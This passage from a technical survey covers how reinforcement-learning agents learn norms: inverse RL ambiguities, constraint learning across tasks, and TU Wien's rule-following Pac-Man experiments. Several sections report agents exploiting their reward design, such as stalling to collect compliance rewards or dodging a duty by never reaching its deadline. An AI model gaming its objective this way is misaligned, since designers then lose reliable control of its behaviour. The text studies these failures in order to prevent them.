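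Most of the shop's 278 "obligations" are probably just steps on the quickest route to the baskets rather than separate duties. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an apparently obligatory action may simply be the best one. The count mainly measures how consistently the demonstrator behaved. If the demonstrator had made the same move on every visit to a cell, the learner would have found an obligation in every visited cell.

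The learner also extracted more general duties from two full shopping trips with different lists. It found the places that both shoppers visited and recorded which propositions had changed between one shared place and the next. From these changes, it inferred that a shopper must eventually have a basket, put something in it, pay and be at the exit. These sentences don't mention particular cells, so they could make sense in another supermarket.

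Scheutz and Little could have checked the learned rules against the simulator's 12 written norms, but they don't report doing so. The norms forbid things such as shoplifting, putting food on the wrong shelf, bumping into people and leaving a cart unattended. None requires a shopper to take a basket or buy anything. Only the learned duty to pay comes close to a written norm, the ban on leaving with unpaid food, and the two still differ. A customer who finds nothing they want and leaves empty-handed breaks the learned duty but no written norm. A customer who walks out with unpaid food and comes back an hour later to pay satisfies "eventually pay" but has broken the ban.

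The designers supplied the propositions about baskets, food and payment. The learner's rule for combining them turned every shared step of the task into a duty, so if both shopping lists had included chicken, it would presumably have produced a duty to get chicken.

### Rules with exceptions

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) reviews methods of "norm mining", which extract norms from records of behaviour or from text. Some methods count how often a behaviour occurs and treat it as a possible norm if the count passes a threshold. Some can't distinguish one person's private rules from the group's. Learners that only observe others also have trouble finding prohibitions that everyone obeys, because there are no violations to detect. Scobee and Sastry's learner avoids this problem only because the designer supplies the reward.

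Alcaraz introduces ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star), an algorithm for learning when a norm applies and when an exception defeats it. It represents reasons as points in a graph, with arrows from each reason to those it attacks. Suppose a wet robot may not recharge unless its battery is almost empty, and this exception doesn't apply if the charger is sparking. In the graph, "battery almost empty" attacks the ban, and "charger sparking" attacks "battery almost empty".

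To reach a verdict, the algorithm removes the reasons that don't apply in the situation. It then accepts every reason that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those reasons attack, and repeats the process with what remains. If the battery is almost empty and there are no sparks, the ban is defeated. Sparks defeat this exception, so the ban applies again.

ARIA learns the graph from a table of situations, each labelled with whether an agent took a particular action. It needs examples of both outcomes, whereas most of the grid learners are given only examples of good behaviour. The vocabulary comes from the table's columns, and an expert can add more convenient terms, such as "small" for anything under 5 cm.

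The thesis illustrates the method with a dataset of cars rated by how good a purchase they would be. In one case, the graph explains a rating of "very good" by the car's medium price, medium luggage space and five or more seats. These are reasons for a classification, and buying a lower-rated car breaks no rule. Alcaraz also compares ARIA's accuracy on several datasets with that of a support vector machine, a standard classifier. High accuracy would show a behavioural match, meaning that the graph reproduces the recorded verdicts, but not that the graph contains the right exceptions, because different graphs can agree on every recorded case.

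A list of exceptions can also miss a rule's purpose. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that approaches to machine ethics have not dealt with the purpose behind a norm, which often "eludes rigid interpretation". If somebody dries the wet robot with a towel, the robot can recharge without defeating the purpose of the drying rule, but it would still break the formula that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues recovered, because it never visited a brown tile. A learner could add an exception for towels only if the designer had given it a term for towels.

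## Can task and rule be told apart when neither is known beforehand?

In most of the experiments so far, the learner knew the task reward, so it could tell when a demonstrator had given some of it up. A learner that doesn't know the task reward can't tell whether a demonstrator that walks around a cell lost anything by taking the longer route. The task may reward walking itself, or something on that route.

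Behaviour depends only on the total reward, which is the task reward minus any penalties. If the total reward for entering a cell is −5, the task reward there may be 0 and the penalty 5, or the task reward may be 20 and the penalty 25. A learner given neither the task reward nor the penalties has to infer the total from behaviour and then split it.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Even the total is hard to recover. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists have the same difficulty when they infer people's preferences from their choices. They want the preferences so they can predict what people would do in conditions nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and rarely changed the rate, so a summary of past purchases gives little idea of what a much lower tax would do. Similarly, a designer wants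 to recover a rule because the next agent may have a task that no demonstrator had.

One ambiguity is the scale of the rewards. An agent that always takes the best route behaves the same if every reward and penalty doubles, so we can't tell from its paths whether a penalty is 5 or 10. The maximum-entropy model fixes the scale only by assuming how consistently the agent chooses the better route.

Another ambiguity, potential-based shaping, affects where the rewards appear. Give every state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and replace the reward $r$ with

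$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The agent's behaviour stays exactly the same. To see why, ignore discounting and set the potential to 10 in one cell and 0 everywhere else. The new reward takes 10 points from the agent when it enters the cell and gives them back when it leaves, so passing through costs the same as before. But anyone who read the new reward would find a penalty of 10 for entering a cell that the agent doesn't mind at all. The same trick can move a real penalty from entering a cell to leaving it.

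Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in the reward inferred from a noisily optimal agent. The result assumes that the learner knows the discount factor, the agent's choice probabilities in every state and how the world responds to actions. The reward is more ambiguous when demonstrations cover only part of a grid, or when the agent optimises perfectly, because even a reward of zero can explain a perfect optimiser's behaviour.

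*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives an extreme example of a reward that fits an agent's behavior without explaining it. The learner sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. If an agent at a fork takes the detour 99% of the time, the detour earns −0.01 and the crossing earns −4.6. These rewards reproduce the agent's choices exactly, but they only record how often it takes each action and identify neither a goal nor a rule.

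The paper proves that any reward in this family, including the table of habits, ranks policies correctly as long as the world and the discount factor stay the same. The exact reward matters if the world changes or if someone wants to interpret the reward's parts. Finding a norm in a reward requires interpreting those parts, so a learner that predicts behaviour perfectly may still be no help in finding the norm.

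### What it takes to pin down the reward

Economists usually choose among the candidates by assuming the reward of one action, the anchor, in every state. In Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is the replacement, whose cost the economist already knows. The agent's choice probabilities show how much better or worse every other action is than the anchor. The anchor's reward then fixes the overall level, so the learner can work out the immediate reward of each action. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this to other normalising assumptions, such as a known average reward across the actions in each state.

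On a grid, a natural anchor would be to assume that standing still earns 0. Suppose the true rule subtracts 1 point for every step the agent spends in a marked cell. The assumption is then wrong in that cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner would infer a penalty of 9 for entering the cell and a reward of 9 for leaving it. Both versions give the same discounted total for a visit of any length, so the learner matches the behaviour perfectly but has the wrong rule.

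Adversarial IRL tries to learn which part is reward and which part is shaping. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the learner's, and trains the learner to make moves that the classifier can't distinguish. The classifier gives a move from $s$ to $s'$ the score

$$g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

where $g$ is supposed to end up as the reward and $h$ as the potential. Kang shows that $g$ matches the true reward, up to a constant, under four restrictions. Dropping any of them can bring the ambiguity back.

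| Restriction | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The reward depends only on the state | Shaping can hide in the reward again |
| Every move has a certain outcome | The score depends on where a move happened to lead, though the demonstrator chose before knowing |
| The available moves link all the states together | Each unlinked group of states can have its own constant |
| Training reaches an exact equilibrium | The score partly reflects an unfinished learner |

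An ordinary gridworld can break the restriction on links. Kang counts two states as linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same place. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard and the agent must move up, down, left or right at every step, black squares link only to black squares and white only to white. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner could add 9.5 to the reward of every white square and subtract 9.5 from every black one. The agent's behaviour would not change, because it has to alternate between colours, but half the board would look heavily penalised. If a later agent could stand still, this reward would encourage it to stop on a white square. Grids where an agent stays put after bumping into the edge avoid the problem, because the agent can reach both colours in one step from an edge square.

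Restricting the reward to states also rules out norms about actions, such as the ban on moving up and to the left in Scobee and Sastry's grid.

Even if all four restrictions hold, $g$ is still the total reward. Adversarial IRL can separate the reward from shaping, but a penalty for breaking a rule is part of the reward, and the method does not distinguish it from the task reward.

A designer can make the split easier by naming the parts in advance. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of the values that matter in a particular setting. Their learner must find a separate reward for each value and a weight for how much each agent cares about it. One of their two simulated test cases is choosing routes on a road network inspired by Shanghai's, where the values are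 correlated. This makes the weights harder to learn, because if the safest road is usually also the quickest, an agent that takes it might care about either. A weighted sum also lets an agent trade any value for another, so it doesn't suit a strict ban.

### One cell, two tasks

Without such a list, the learner can compare what agents do on different tasks. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step and always takes the best route. On one task, it takes a 2-step detour around a cell, which shows only that the penalty for entering the cell is more than 2. On another task, avoiding the cell requires a 10-step detour. The table shows what the learner can conclude from each combination of routes, assuming that any penalty is the same on both tasks.

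| Detour of 2 steps | Detour of 10 steps | Penalty for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Agent detours | Agent detours | More than 10, with no upper limit |
| Agent detours | Agent crosses | Between 2 and 10 |
| Agent crosses | Agent crosses | Less than 2 |
| Agent crosses | Agent detours | No single penalty fits |

If the agent detours both times, the lower bound rises from 2 to 10. A third task with a detour of 50 steps could raise it to 50, but no finite detour can prove that the cell is strictly forbidden. A single crossing rules out a strict ban, unless it was an accident.

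In the last row, the agent accepts a 10-step detour after refusing a 2-step one. The tasks must differ in some other way, such as a fragile load on the longer trip. This result would be evidence against a task-independent penalty, so the comparison does test whether the tasks share a rule.

The bounds depend on knowing the penalty for each step. An agent may lose 1 point per step on a task where speed matters and nothing on a task where it doesn't. When steps carry no penalty, a 10-step detour reveals nothing about the cell. A learner that knows neither reward therefore has to assume that some part of the task, such as the step penalty, stays the same across tasks.

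When an agent avoids the cell on both tasks, the reason is less likely to be specific to either task. The agent may be following a rule, but a lasting dislike of the cell would explain this equally well. Watching more agents helps tell the two apart only if their dislikes are unrelated. If one agent in five has a private reason to avoid the cell, and these reasons are independent, ten agents would all avoid it about once in ten million cases. But if they all dislike the cell for the same reason, such as its smell, ten agents are hardly better evidence of a rule than one.

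### Many tasks with known rewards

A second task can also show which cell on a route is forbidden. Suppose a demonstrator ignores a higher-reward route through cells A, B and C. At least one of the three must be forbidden, but this demonstration doesn't show which. If someone on another task walks through A and C, the forbidden cell must be B. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) uses this kind of reasoning. Its algorithm samples routes that the demonstrators could have taken but must have been unsafe, then searches for a forbidden region consistent with both those routes and the demonstrations.

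Kim and colleagues developed a version that works with neural networks. Their learner knows the reward for every task, so it solves only part of the problem, but it shows how much a variety of tasks can help. It alternates between two steps:

1. For each task, it finds the policy with the highest reward under its current guess at the rule.
2. It looks for a new rule that these policies break more than the experts do, considering only rules that the experts keep.

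One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, divided into 10-by-10 cells to display the results. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as a violation, so the walls were a rule rather than a physical barrier. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal on the right-hand side of the maze.

With data from one task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate rule for each task and then combining the ten rules also failed. When the learner trained a single rule on all ten tasks, it recovered approximately the right walls. This makes sense because in joint training any expert's visit to a cell is evidence that the cell is allowed, while a learner that sees only one task has no such evidence about most of the maze. The comparison supports using several tasks, although Kim and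 colleagues show the recovered walls in a picture and don't report how many cells were wrong.

To identify a rule exactly, Kim and colleagues require as many distinct experts, each with its own task, as there are state-action pairs. On a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves, that is 648. No expert's pattern of visits may be a mixture of the others', and each expert must be able to earn more reward by breaking the rule. The theorem also requires every expert to take every available action in every reachable state at least occasionally, so it can apply to a rule that caps average cost, but not to one that keeps every expert out of a cell entirely.

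They call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems and propose the weaker goal of doing well on average over future tasks drawn from the same distribution as the observed ones. The number of tasks that suffices then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, but it can still be large. A 10-by-10 board has $2^{100}$ possible sets of walls. By their formula, a learner needs about 3,700 tasks to estimate, with 95% confidence and to within a tenth of the largest possible value, how well every candidate fits. The maze experiment succeeded with ten, so the formula probably greatly overestimates the number needed in worlds like this one.

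With enough tasks and training, the theorem guarantees that the learner will earn nearly as much reward as the experts and break the true rule hardly more often, on average over tasks. The guarantee extends to new tasks, but the learned rule can still be wrong in situations those tasks rarely reach. The experts must be safe but need not be optimal. In separate tests on a speed limit and a boundary, the learner was given the form of the rule and recovered it almost exactly. When the experts' actions were noisy, it no longer recovered the exact rule, but it still found a policy that earned more reward than the experts and was just as safe.

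### A safe set when the rewards are unknown

In Lindner and colleagues' method, the learner doesn't know the demonstrators' rewards, and each shared rule is a cap on average cost. For each demonstrator, the learner records the average number of visits to each cell, giving later visits less weight. It treats a policy as safe if the policy's averages are a mixture of the demonstrators' averages. If two demonstrators each stay within a cap, an agent that tosses a coin to choose which one to copy also stays within it on average.

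This guarantees safety even if the demonstrators are bad at their tasks, as long as all of them are safe. It is also very cautious. If two demonstrators' routes cross in the middle of a grid, the safe set includes an agent that picks one route at the start but excludes an agent that switches routes at the crossing.

If the rule bans particular cells, switching routes at the crossing is harmless, because the demonstrators have already visited every cell on the new route. But if the rule allows three visits per trip to muddy cells, switching can break it. An agent makes six visits if it starts on a route with three before the crossing and switches to one with three after it. The learner isn't given the type of rule. Lindner and colleagues prove that the learner can't safely enlarge the set, because for any policy outside it, there are rewards and rules under which every demonstrator behaves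 optimally and that policy is unsafe.

They also explain why IRL can't replace the safe set with one shared penalty. If an agent has two actions and may take each at most half the time, the only permitted policy is to toss a coin. Without the rule, a coin toss is optimal only if the two actions are equally good after the penalty is subtracted. If one task rewards both actions equally, their penalties must be equal. If another task rewards the second action by one point more, that action's penalty must be one point higher, so no single penalty works for both tasks. This argument applies to caps on averages. When a rule bans some cells and a safe route exists, a large enough penalty works for any fixed set of tasks on a finite grid.

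Their main grid experiment used 10-by-10 boards with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that agents could visit only a limited amount. They ran 100 random versions of each of three tests:

- In the same world with the same kinds of goals, the learner was always safe and approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew.
- With new goals, it was again safe.
- When 20% of moves were random in training and none were in the test, it was still safe.

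The IRL methods broke the rules in all three tests, and one of them even knew the demonstrators' true rewards.

A much simpler baseline stored the demonstrators' policies and used whichever earned the most on the new task. It matched the new method exactly in the first two tests. This supports a criticism by Kim and colleagues, who say the method only replays what the experts did and could do very badly on a new task. The baseline became unsafe in the third test, which removed random moves, because a policy that was safe with them can exceed the limits on visits to certain cells without them. The new method computes a new policy whose averages stay inside the safe set, so in this test it did more than replay the experts' behavior.

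The same pattern appeared in a driving simulator, where the learner saw demonstrations of left and right turns and then had to drive straight. It drove safely and earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. When it couldn't find a policy inside the safe set, it stopped before the junction. Cars trained with IRL usually avoided crashes, which would have hurt their task reward anyway, but ignored rules that slowed them down, such as speed limits.

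Lindner and colleagues also calculate how many demonstrators are enough to make the safe set as good as the true one for most new tasks. Their proof assumes that demonstrators are optimal and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. The number depends on how many corners the true safe set has, where a corner is a safe policy that isn't a mixture of others. With 100 corners and a 5% chance of falling short on a new task, the bound is about 15,200 demonstrators. The number of corners can grow extremely fast with the number of features, so the bound has little practical use on a large grid.

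### What nobody did

If demonstrators are optimal, the learner can sometimes prove that a policy is forbidden without knowing anyone's reward. Suppose agents differ only in how often they use a footpath, and each agent's reward rises or falls in proportion to its trips. One demonstrator never uses the path, and another uses it three times a week. The second demonstrator's reward must rise with each trip, because otherwise it would make fewer. It would therefore make more than three trips if it could, so the limit must be three trips a week.

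Lindner and colleagues extend this reasoning to any number of features and sort policies into safe, unsafe and undecided. A policy is unsafe if it would have earned some demonstrator more reward than the demonstrator's own behavior did, whatever that demonstrator's exact reward function. They suggest that a learner could choose what to investigate next from the undecided policies.

A cell that no demonstrator enters stays undecided, however many tasks the demonstrators have. Nobody's behaviour shows a wish to enter it, so the learner can't infer that a rule held anyone back. Lindner and colleagues prove that for every undecided policy, some combination of rewards and rules makes all the demonstrators optimal and still allows the policy. For the unvisited cell, the demonstrators might all simply dislike it, with no rule against entering. A cautious agent should stay out of the cell, but the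 learner needs other evidence to find out whether a rule forbids it, such as a sanction against someone who goes in.

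## What goes wrong when Pac-Man is given the rule in writing?

An agent that has to infer a rule may break it because it inferred the wrong one. Researchers at TU Wien avoided this problem by writing Pac-Man's rules in a formal logic and using a program to detect violations. Because the rules are separate from the task, any remaining violations come from difficulty following them rather than discovering them.

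### A filter on Pac-Man's moves

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a supervisor that uses a theorem prover to restrict the moves of a trained Pac-Man. At every step, the prover combines the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts with the written rules to work out which moves are forbidden. Pac-Man's policy then chooses the best of the remaining moves. The rules forbid any move that could end in eating a ghost, because each ghost's next move is uncertain. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor scores each by how many rules it keeps and breaks, and allows the least bad.

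In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) ran larger tests in the maze that Noothigattu and colleagues had used. They tried the filter on two policies trained only on the game's points. The "hungry" policy chased scared ghosts. The "safe" policy used features that don't distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it avoided them all. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games.

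| Policy | Filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Off | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.740 |
| Hungry | On | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Safe | Off | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| Safe | On | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |

The filter prevented nearly all of the hungry policy's violations without making it win less often. But the safe policy, with no rule, scored about the same and ate almost as few ghosts.

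Most of the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was caught in a corridor between two scared ghosts. He might eat a ghost if he moved either way, or even if he stood still, because a ghost could walk into him. Neufeld and colleagues prove that he runs out of permitted moves only in this position or when a single ghost traps him in a dead end. The filter checks only the next move, so it doesn't steer him away from these positions.

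When the researchers added a rule banning the cells that hold the capsules, the ghosts never became scared and Pac-Man ate none of them, but he won only 13.9% of his games. He doesn't need the capsules to win, but the ban created four more places where a ghost could trap him, and his policy had never learned about the ban. If the policy kept ranking the blocked move first and standing still second, Pac-Man might wait there until a ghost caught him. When the researchers banned a region around each capsule, including dots he needed, he won no games.

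Neufeld and colleagues also tried an exception that allowed Pac-Man to eat any ghost once he had eaten one. In 1,000 games he ate 97 ghosts and broke the ban 55 times, compared with 43 times under the plain ban. They suggest that points from the later, permitted ghosts taught him to get into positions where he had to eat the first one. That explanation is plausible, but the 12 extra violations could also be due to chance.

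### Counting violations as a second score

The filter's main weakness is that Pac-Man's policy plans without considering the rule. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* therefore used the theorem prover during training. Pac-Man lost 1 point on a separate score whenever the prover found a violation. The paper combined this score with the game's points either in a weighted sum or by strict priority, where Pac-Man minimised expected violations first and used the game's points only to choose among moves that tied.

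The test used a 5-by-3 board with 11 dots, one ghost and one capsule. After 9,000 training games, both ways of combining the scores had produced the same policy.

| Trained on | Filter during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | Off | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Points only | On | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Points and violations | Off | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
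| Points and violations | On | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

On this board, the filter alone stopped the violations but ruined Pac-Man's play. Training on violations let him plan within the rule, although he still ate a ghost about once in seven games. Using both gave the most wins and almost no violations.

Pac-Man's features could also stop him from following a rule correctly. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the policy estimated its scores from features instead of storing them in a table. The designer gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, and he kept avoiding both. His features counted the ghosts nearby but didn't record their colours. Once the designer added a separate feature for each colour, he ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game and 0.02 orange ones.

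### When the rule always comes first

Strict priority worked on the small board, but in the larger maze Pac-Man stayed at his starting position, where he had no chance of breaking the rule. The difference probably comes from how he broke ties. A table can record exactly zero expected violations for several moves, so he can choose among them by points. Estimates based on features are almost never exactly equal, so a tiny difference in estimated risk can determine his move, no matter how many points he could earn elsewhere.

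Perfect estimates wouldn't solve the whole problem. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, so if the garage is perfectly safe, the car will never leave it.

One remedy is to treat small differences in risk as ties. Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that consider every move whose expected violations are within a set tolerance of the lowest, then choose the one with the highest expected score. He used the same small board and trained five copies of each agent for 19,000 games. Agents that stored their estimates in a table won 95.5% of test games and ate 37 ghosts per 1,000 games. Agents that used a neural network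 won 95.0% and ate about one ghost per 1,000. The best of these won every game, ate no ghosts and averaged 597 points, out of a possible 599 without eating the ghost.

The table-based agents had eaten 118 ghosts per 1,000 games after 9,000 training games, so many of the earlier violations on this board probably came from too little training.

Schiehl also trained a neural-network agent in the full 20-by-11 maze, where it performed worse than on the small board. It may have needed more than the 9,000 training games it got, but training was slow. Even on the small board, training and testing a neural-network agent with the rule took nearly eight hours, compared with 40 minutes for one without it, partly because the program called the theorem prover after every move.

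### Paying Pac-Man to obey

A restraining bolt is a set of formulas in temporal logic, each assigned a point value. An automaton tracks each formula, as with the drying rule, and the agent sees the automaton's state along with the board. The original version rewarded an agent for satisfying the formulas. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalised violations instead.

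They made this change because rewards for compliance can teach an agent to prolong the game. Pac-Man complies with a ban on eating ghosts even when there is no ghost he could eat. He loses 1 point on each step, so if he earned 2 points for each step on which he complied, he would gain a net point for every step he delayed winning (leaving aside discounting and the risk of being caught). With a penalty for violations instead, he gains nothing by waiting.

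The choice of scheme matters because Pac-Man can influence when the game ends. If every game had the same length, the two schemes would lead to the same behaviour, because the reward for compliance would add the same constant to every policy's total.

### How large does the penalty have to be?

A penalty also has to be large enough. Suppose Pac-Man can follow one of three policies: the first averages 1,600 points and 1.7 ghosts per game, the second 1,250 points and 0.1 ghosts, and the third 1,200 points and no ghosts. The third policy beats the first if the penalty per ghost is more than 400/1.7, or about 235 points. To beat the second, the penalty must be more than 50/0.1, or 500 points. In general, the penalty $w$ must satisfy

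$$w>\frac{V(\pi)-V(\pi^*)}{n(\pi)-n(\pi^*)}$$

for every policy $\pi$ that breaks the rule more often than the desired policy $\pi^*$, where $V$ is a policy's expected score and $n$ is its expected number of violations.

According to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved in 2021 that a sufficient weight always exists if some policy minimises expected violations from every state. They compute the convex hull, which contains every policy that is best for some combination of weights, so the designer can calculate the weight at which the desired policy beats all the others.

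Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) applies this idea to restraining bolts by treating each norm as a separate objective. A Robohub article of the same name explains that designers had previously set the penalties by trial and error, with no guarantee that the best policy would minimise violations. The 2025 method calculates the penalties needed to enforce a strict order of priority among the norms.

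The calculation quickly becomes too large because each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states, and the method has to find all the policies on the hull. Even in a fairly small world, finding the penalties for two norms took up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

Strict priority can also be extreme. If a fourth policy averaged 1,300 points and ate one ghost in 1,000 games, then by the formula the penalty would have to exceed 100,000 points to make Pac-Man abandon that policy. A designer might reasonably prefer to accept one eaten ghost per 1,000 games.

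### Duties that begin with a violation

Some duties apply only after an agent has broken another rule. The standard example in philosophy is that Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Logicians call the second requirement a contrary-to-duty obligation.

A single penalty for any violation can't enforce such a duty. Suppose an agent must do A, and if it fails to do A, it must do B rather than C. The agent can take only one action at a time, so the theorem prover treats the duty to do A as a ban on both B and C. B and C then carry the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer B.

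The filter can rank actions that break rules, because it counts how many rules each one breaks. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man ate a ghost, he had to do it while standing still. They then examined a recorded position in which he had no permitted moves. With the new rule, moving east or west would break both rules, while standing still would break only the original ban on eating ghosts, so the filter selected standing still. The logic gave the intended answer in this position, but they didn't test the rule over whole games.

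A restraining bolt has a separate automaton and penalty for each norm, so the agent receives a larger total penalty for breaking two norms than for breaking one. After most violations, the automaton resets so that it can detect the next one.

### Conflicting norms in a deep-learning test

The 2026 study by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler combined restraining bolts with neural networks. Its 5-by-18 maze had 55 dots, two ghosts and two capsules, with a maximum score of 1,795. The researchers wrote four norms and tested them in six combinations:

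- Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- As an exception, he may eat the blue ghost.
- He must eat a ghost before his score reaches 100.
- If he eats a ghost, he must then stand still for a turn.

The experiments used two learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much reward each action will bring, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly.

Exact penalties were out of reach, so the researchers searched for good ones. For each combination of norms, they tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. They trained five policies with each set and gave the set a score of

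$$\zeta=\frac{\bar R}{R_{\max}}+\sum_i b^{w(i)}f_i$$

$\bar R$ is the average reward, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $f_i$ falls from 1 towards 0 as violations of norm $i$ increase. The designer gives each norm a rank $w(i)$ and chooses $b$. The search used $b = 10$, so a norm of rank 2 counts ten times as much as one of rank 1, but a large enough improvement on the lower norm can still outweigh a slight loss on the higher one.

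Training a policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so a search at that length would take about 2,500 core-hours.

The table shows the main results. Each row averages 20 newly trained policies, with 10,000 test games per policy.

| Norms | Learner | Games won | Average score | Duty to eat a ghost missed, per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten, per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
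| None (violations counted anyway) | DQN | 84% | 1,490 | 0.65 | 3.71 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | 93% | 869 | – | 0.009 |
| Eat only blue ghosts | DQN | 90% | 1,214 | – | 0.053 |
| Eat a ghost before 100 points | PPO | 83% | 1,441 | 0.056 | – |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | PPO | 82% | 909 | 0.036 | 1.03 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before 100 points | DQN | 18% | 44 | 0.406 | 0.093 |
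| The same conflict, plus standing still afterwards | PPO | 90% | 1,030 | 0.033 | 1.10 |
| Eat only blue ghosts, and eat one before 100 points | DQN | 89% | 1,223 | 0.173 | 0.206 |

The plain ban was easy to follow. Under it, the DQN agent did better than two earlier methods, which plan with a hand-written model of the game and had averaged 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts eaten per game. With blue ghosts allowed, DQN no longer beat both, because the better of the two methods ate only 0.03 forbidden ghosts per game. PPO ate slightly fewer, 0.024, but it also ate less than half as many permitted blue ghosts as it did with no norms. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO's features made the two ghosts hard to tell apart.

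When one norm forbids eating ghosts and a higher-ranked norm requires eating one before the score reaches 100, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost. The PPO agent came close to this, but the DQN agent failed badly. It violated the duty in about 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the other half or so, its score must never have reached 100, whether it lost early or stalled, so no violation was counted. Penalising violations removes the incentive to collect rewards for obedience, but an agent can still escape a duty by never reaching its deadline.

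PPO broke the duty to stand still after eating a ghost only about three times in 1,000 games, and DQN never broke it. This shows that the agents can learn a contrary-to-duty obligation, but the test was easy because standing still for a turn normally loses Pac-Man one point, while the smallest penalty in the search was 50.

The two norms in the last row of the table don't really conflict, because eating a blue ghost satisfies both. DQN still broke each of them in roughly one game out of five or six. With a different set of penalties, it missed the duty only 0.078 times and ate 0.052 forbidden ghosts per game, while winning just as often. Many of its violations therefore came from poorly chosen penalties.

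Neufeld and colleagues also tested different values of $b$ with these two norms. As they raised $b$ towards strict priority, the search favoured penalties that made Pac-Man slightly better at eating a ghost in time but much worse at leaving the orange ghost alone.

In a separate trading game, the search and the exact method produced different penalties, but the agent learned the same policy with both. The exact method looks for the smallest penalties that work, and larger ones can produce the same behaviour.

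The researchers also trained DQN agents on images of the game. Under the plain ban, these agents ate about one ghost every 1,000 games. When blue ghosts were allowed, they ate about one orange ghost every ten games, because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. Training failed on the combinations that included both the ban and the duty to eat a ghost. Pac-Man gets the penalty for breaking the ban as soon as he eats a ghost, but he gets the penalty for missing the duty only when his score reaches 100, long after the moves that caused it.

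The designers supplied a program that reported events such as "Pac-Man ate the blue ghost", so even the agents that learned from images didn't have to recognise violations themselves. The automata used those reports to track the norms. Neufeld and colleagues note that if an agent had to learn to recognise these events, its mistakes could lead to penalties for permitted moves and no penalties for real violations.

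## Can a newcomer work out a rule from others' behaviour and sanctions?

The Pac-Man agents at TU Wien were given their rules in writing. A newcomer to a group usually has to work the rules out by watching how the members behave and how they react to one another. These reactions can show whether the members avoid a cell because of a rule or because they all dislike it, which their behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

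### What a sanction adds

A sanction, meaning a visible response to a violation, shows that an act is forbidden even when agents lose no reward by avoiding it. Scobee and Sastry's learner never found the ban on moving up and to the left, because agents crossing the grid from left to right had no use for the move. If one agent had made the move and been punished, the learner could have found the ban from that single event. If a group reliably punishes violations, a learner can also infer that an unpunished act is allowed.

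A sanction doesn't usually identify the rule, though. Suppose an agent in an orange shirt leaves a café by the left door on turn 7, and a red X appears over its head. The rule may forbid everyone from using the left door, forbid only agents in orange shirts from using it, or forbid moving on odd-numbered turns. If an agent in a green shirt then leaves by the same door on turn 9 without an X, only the rule about orange shirts fits both observations.

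Sanctions between people are harder to read than a red X. *Reading the Room* (2026) lists silence, avoidance and exclusion among the common ones, and a newcomer may not notice them, let alone connect them to a particular act. *SCENE* (2026) tests language models on feedback closer to these sanctions, in simulated group chats whose members follow a hidden norm.

A program can use clear sanctions as labels for behaviour. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent could see all the sanctions in its group. Each agent used a classifier to sort the behaviour it observed into approved and disapproved, and had a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punished. Social norms emerged in groups of these agents.

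### Updating beliefs about a list of norms

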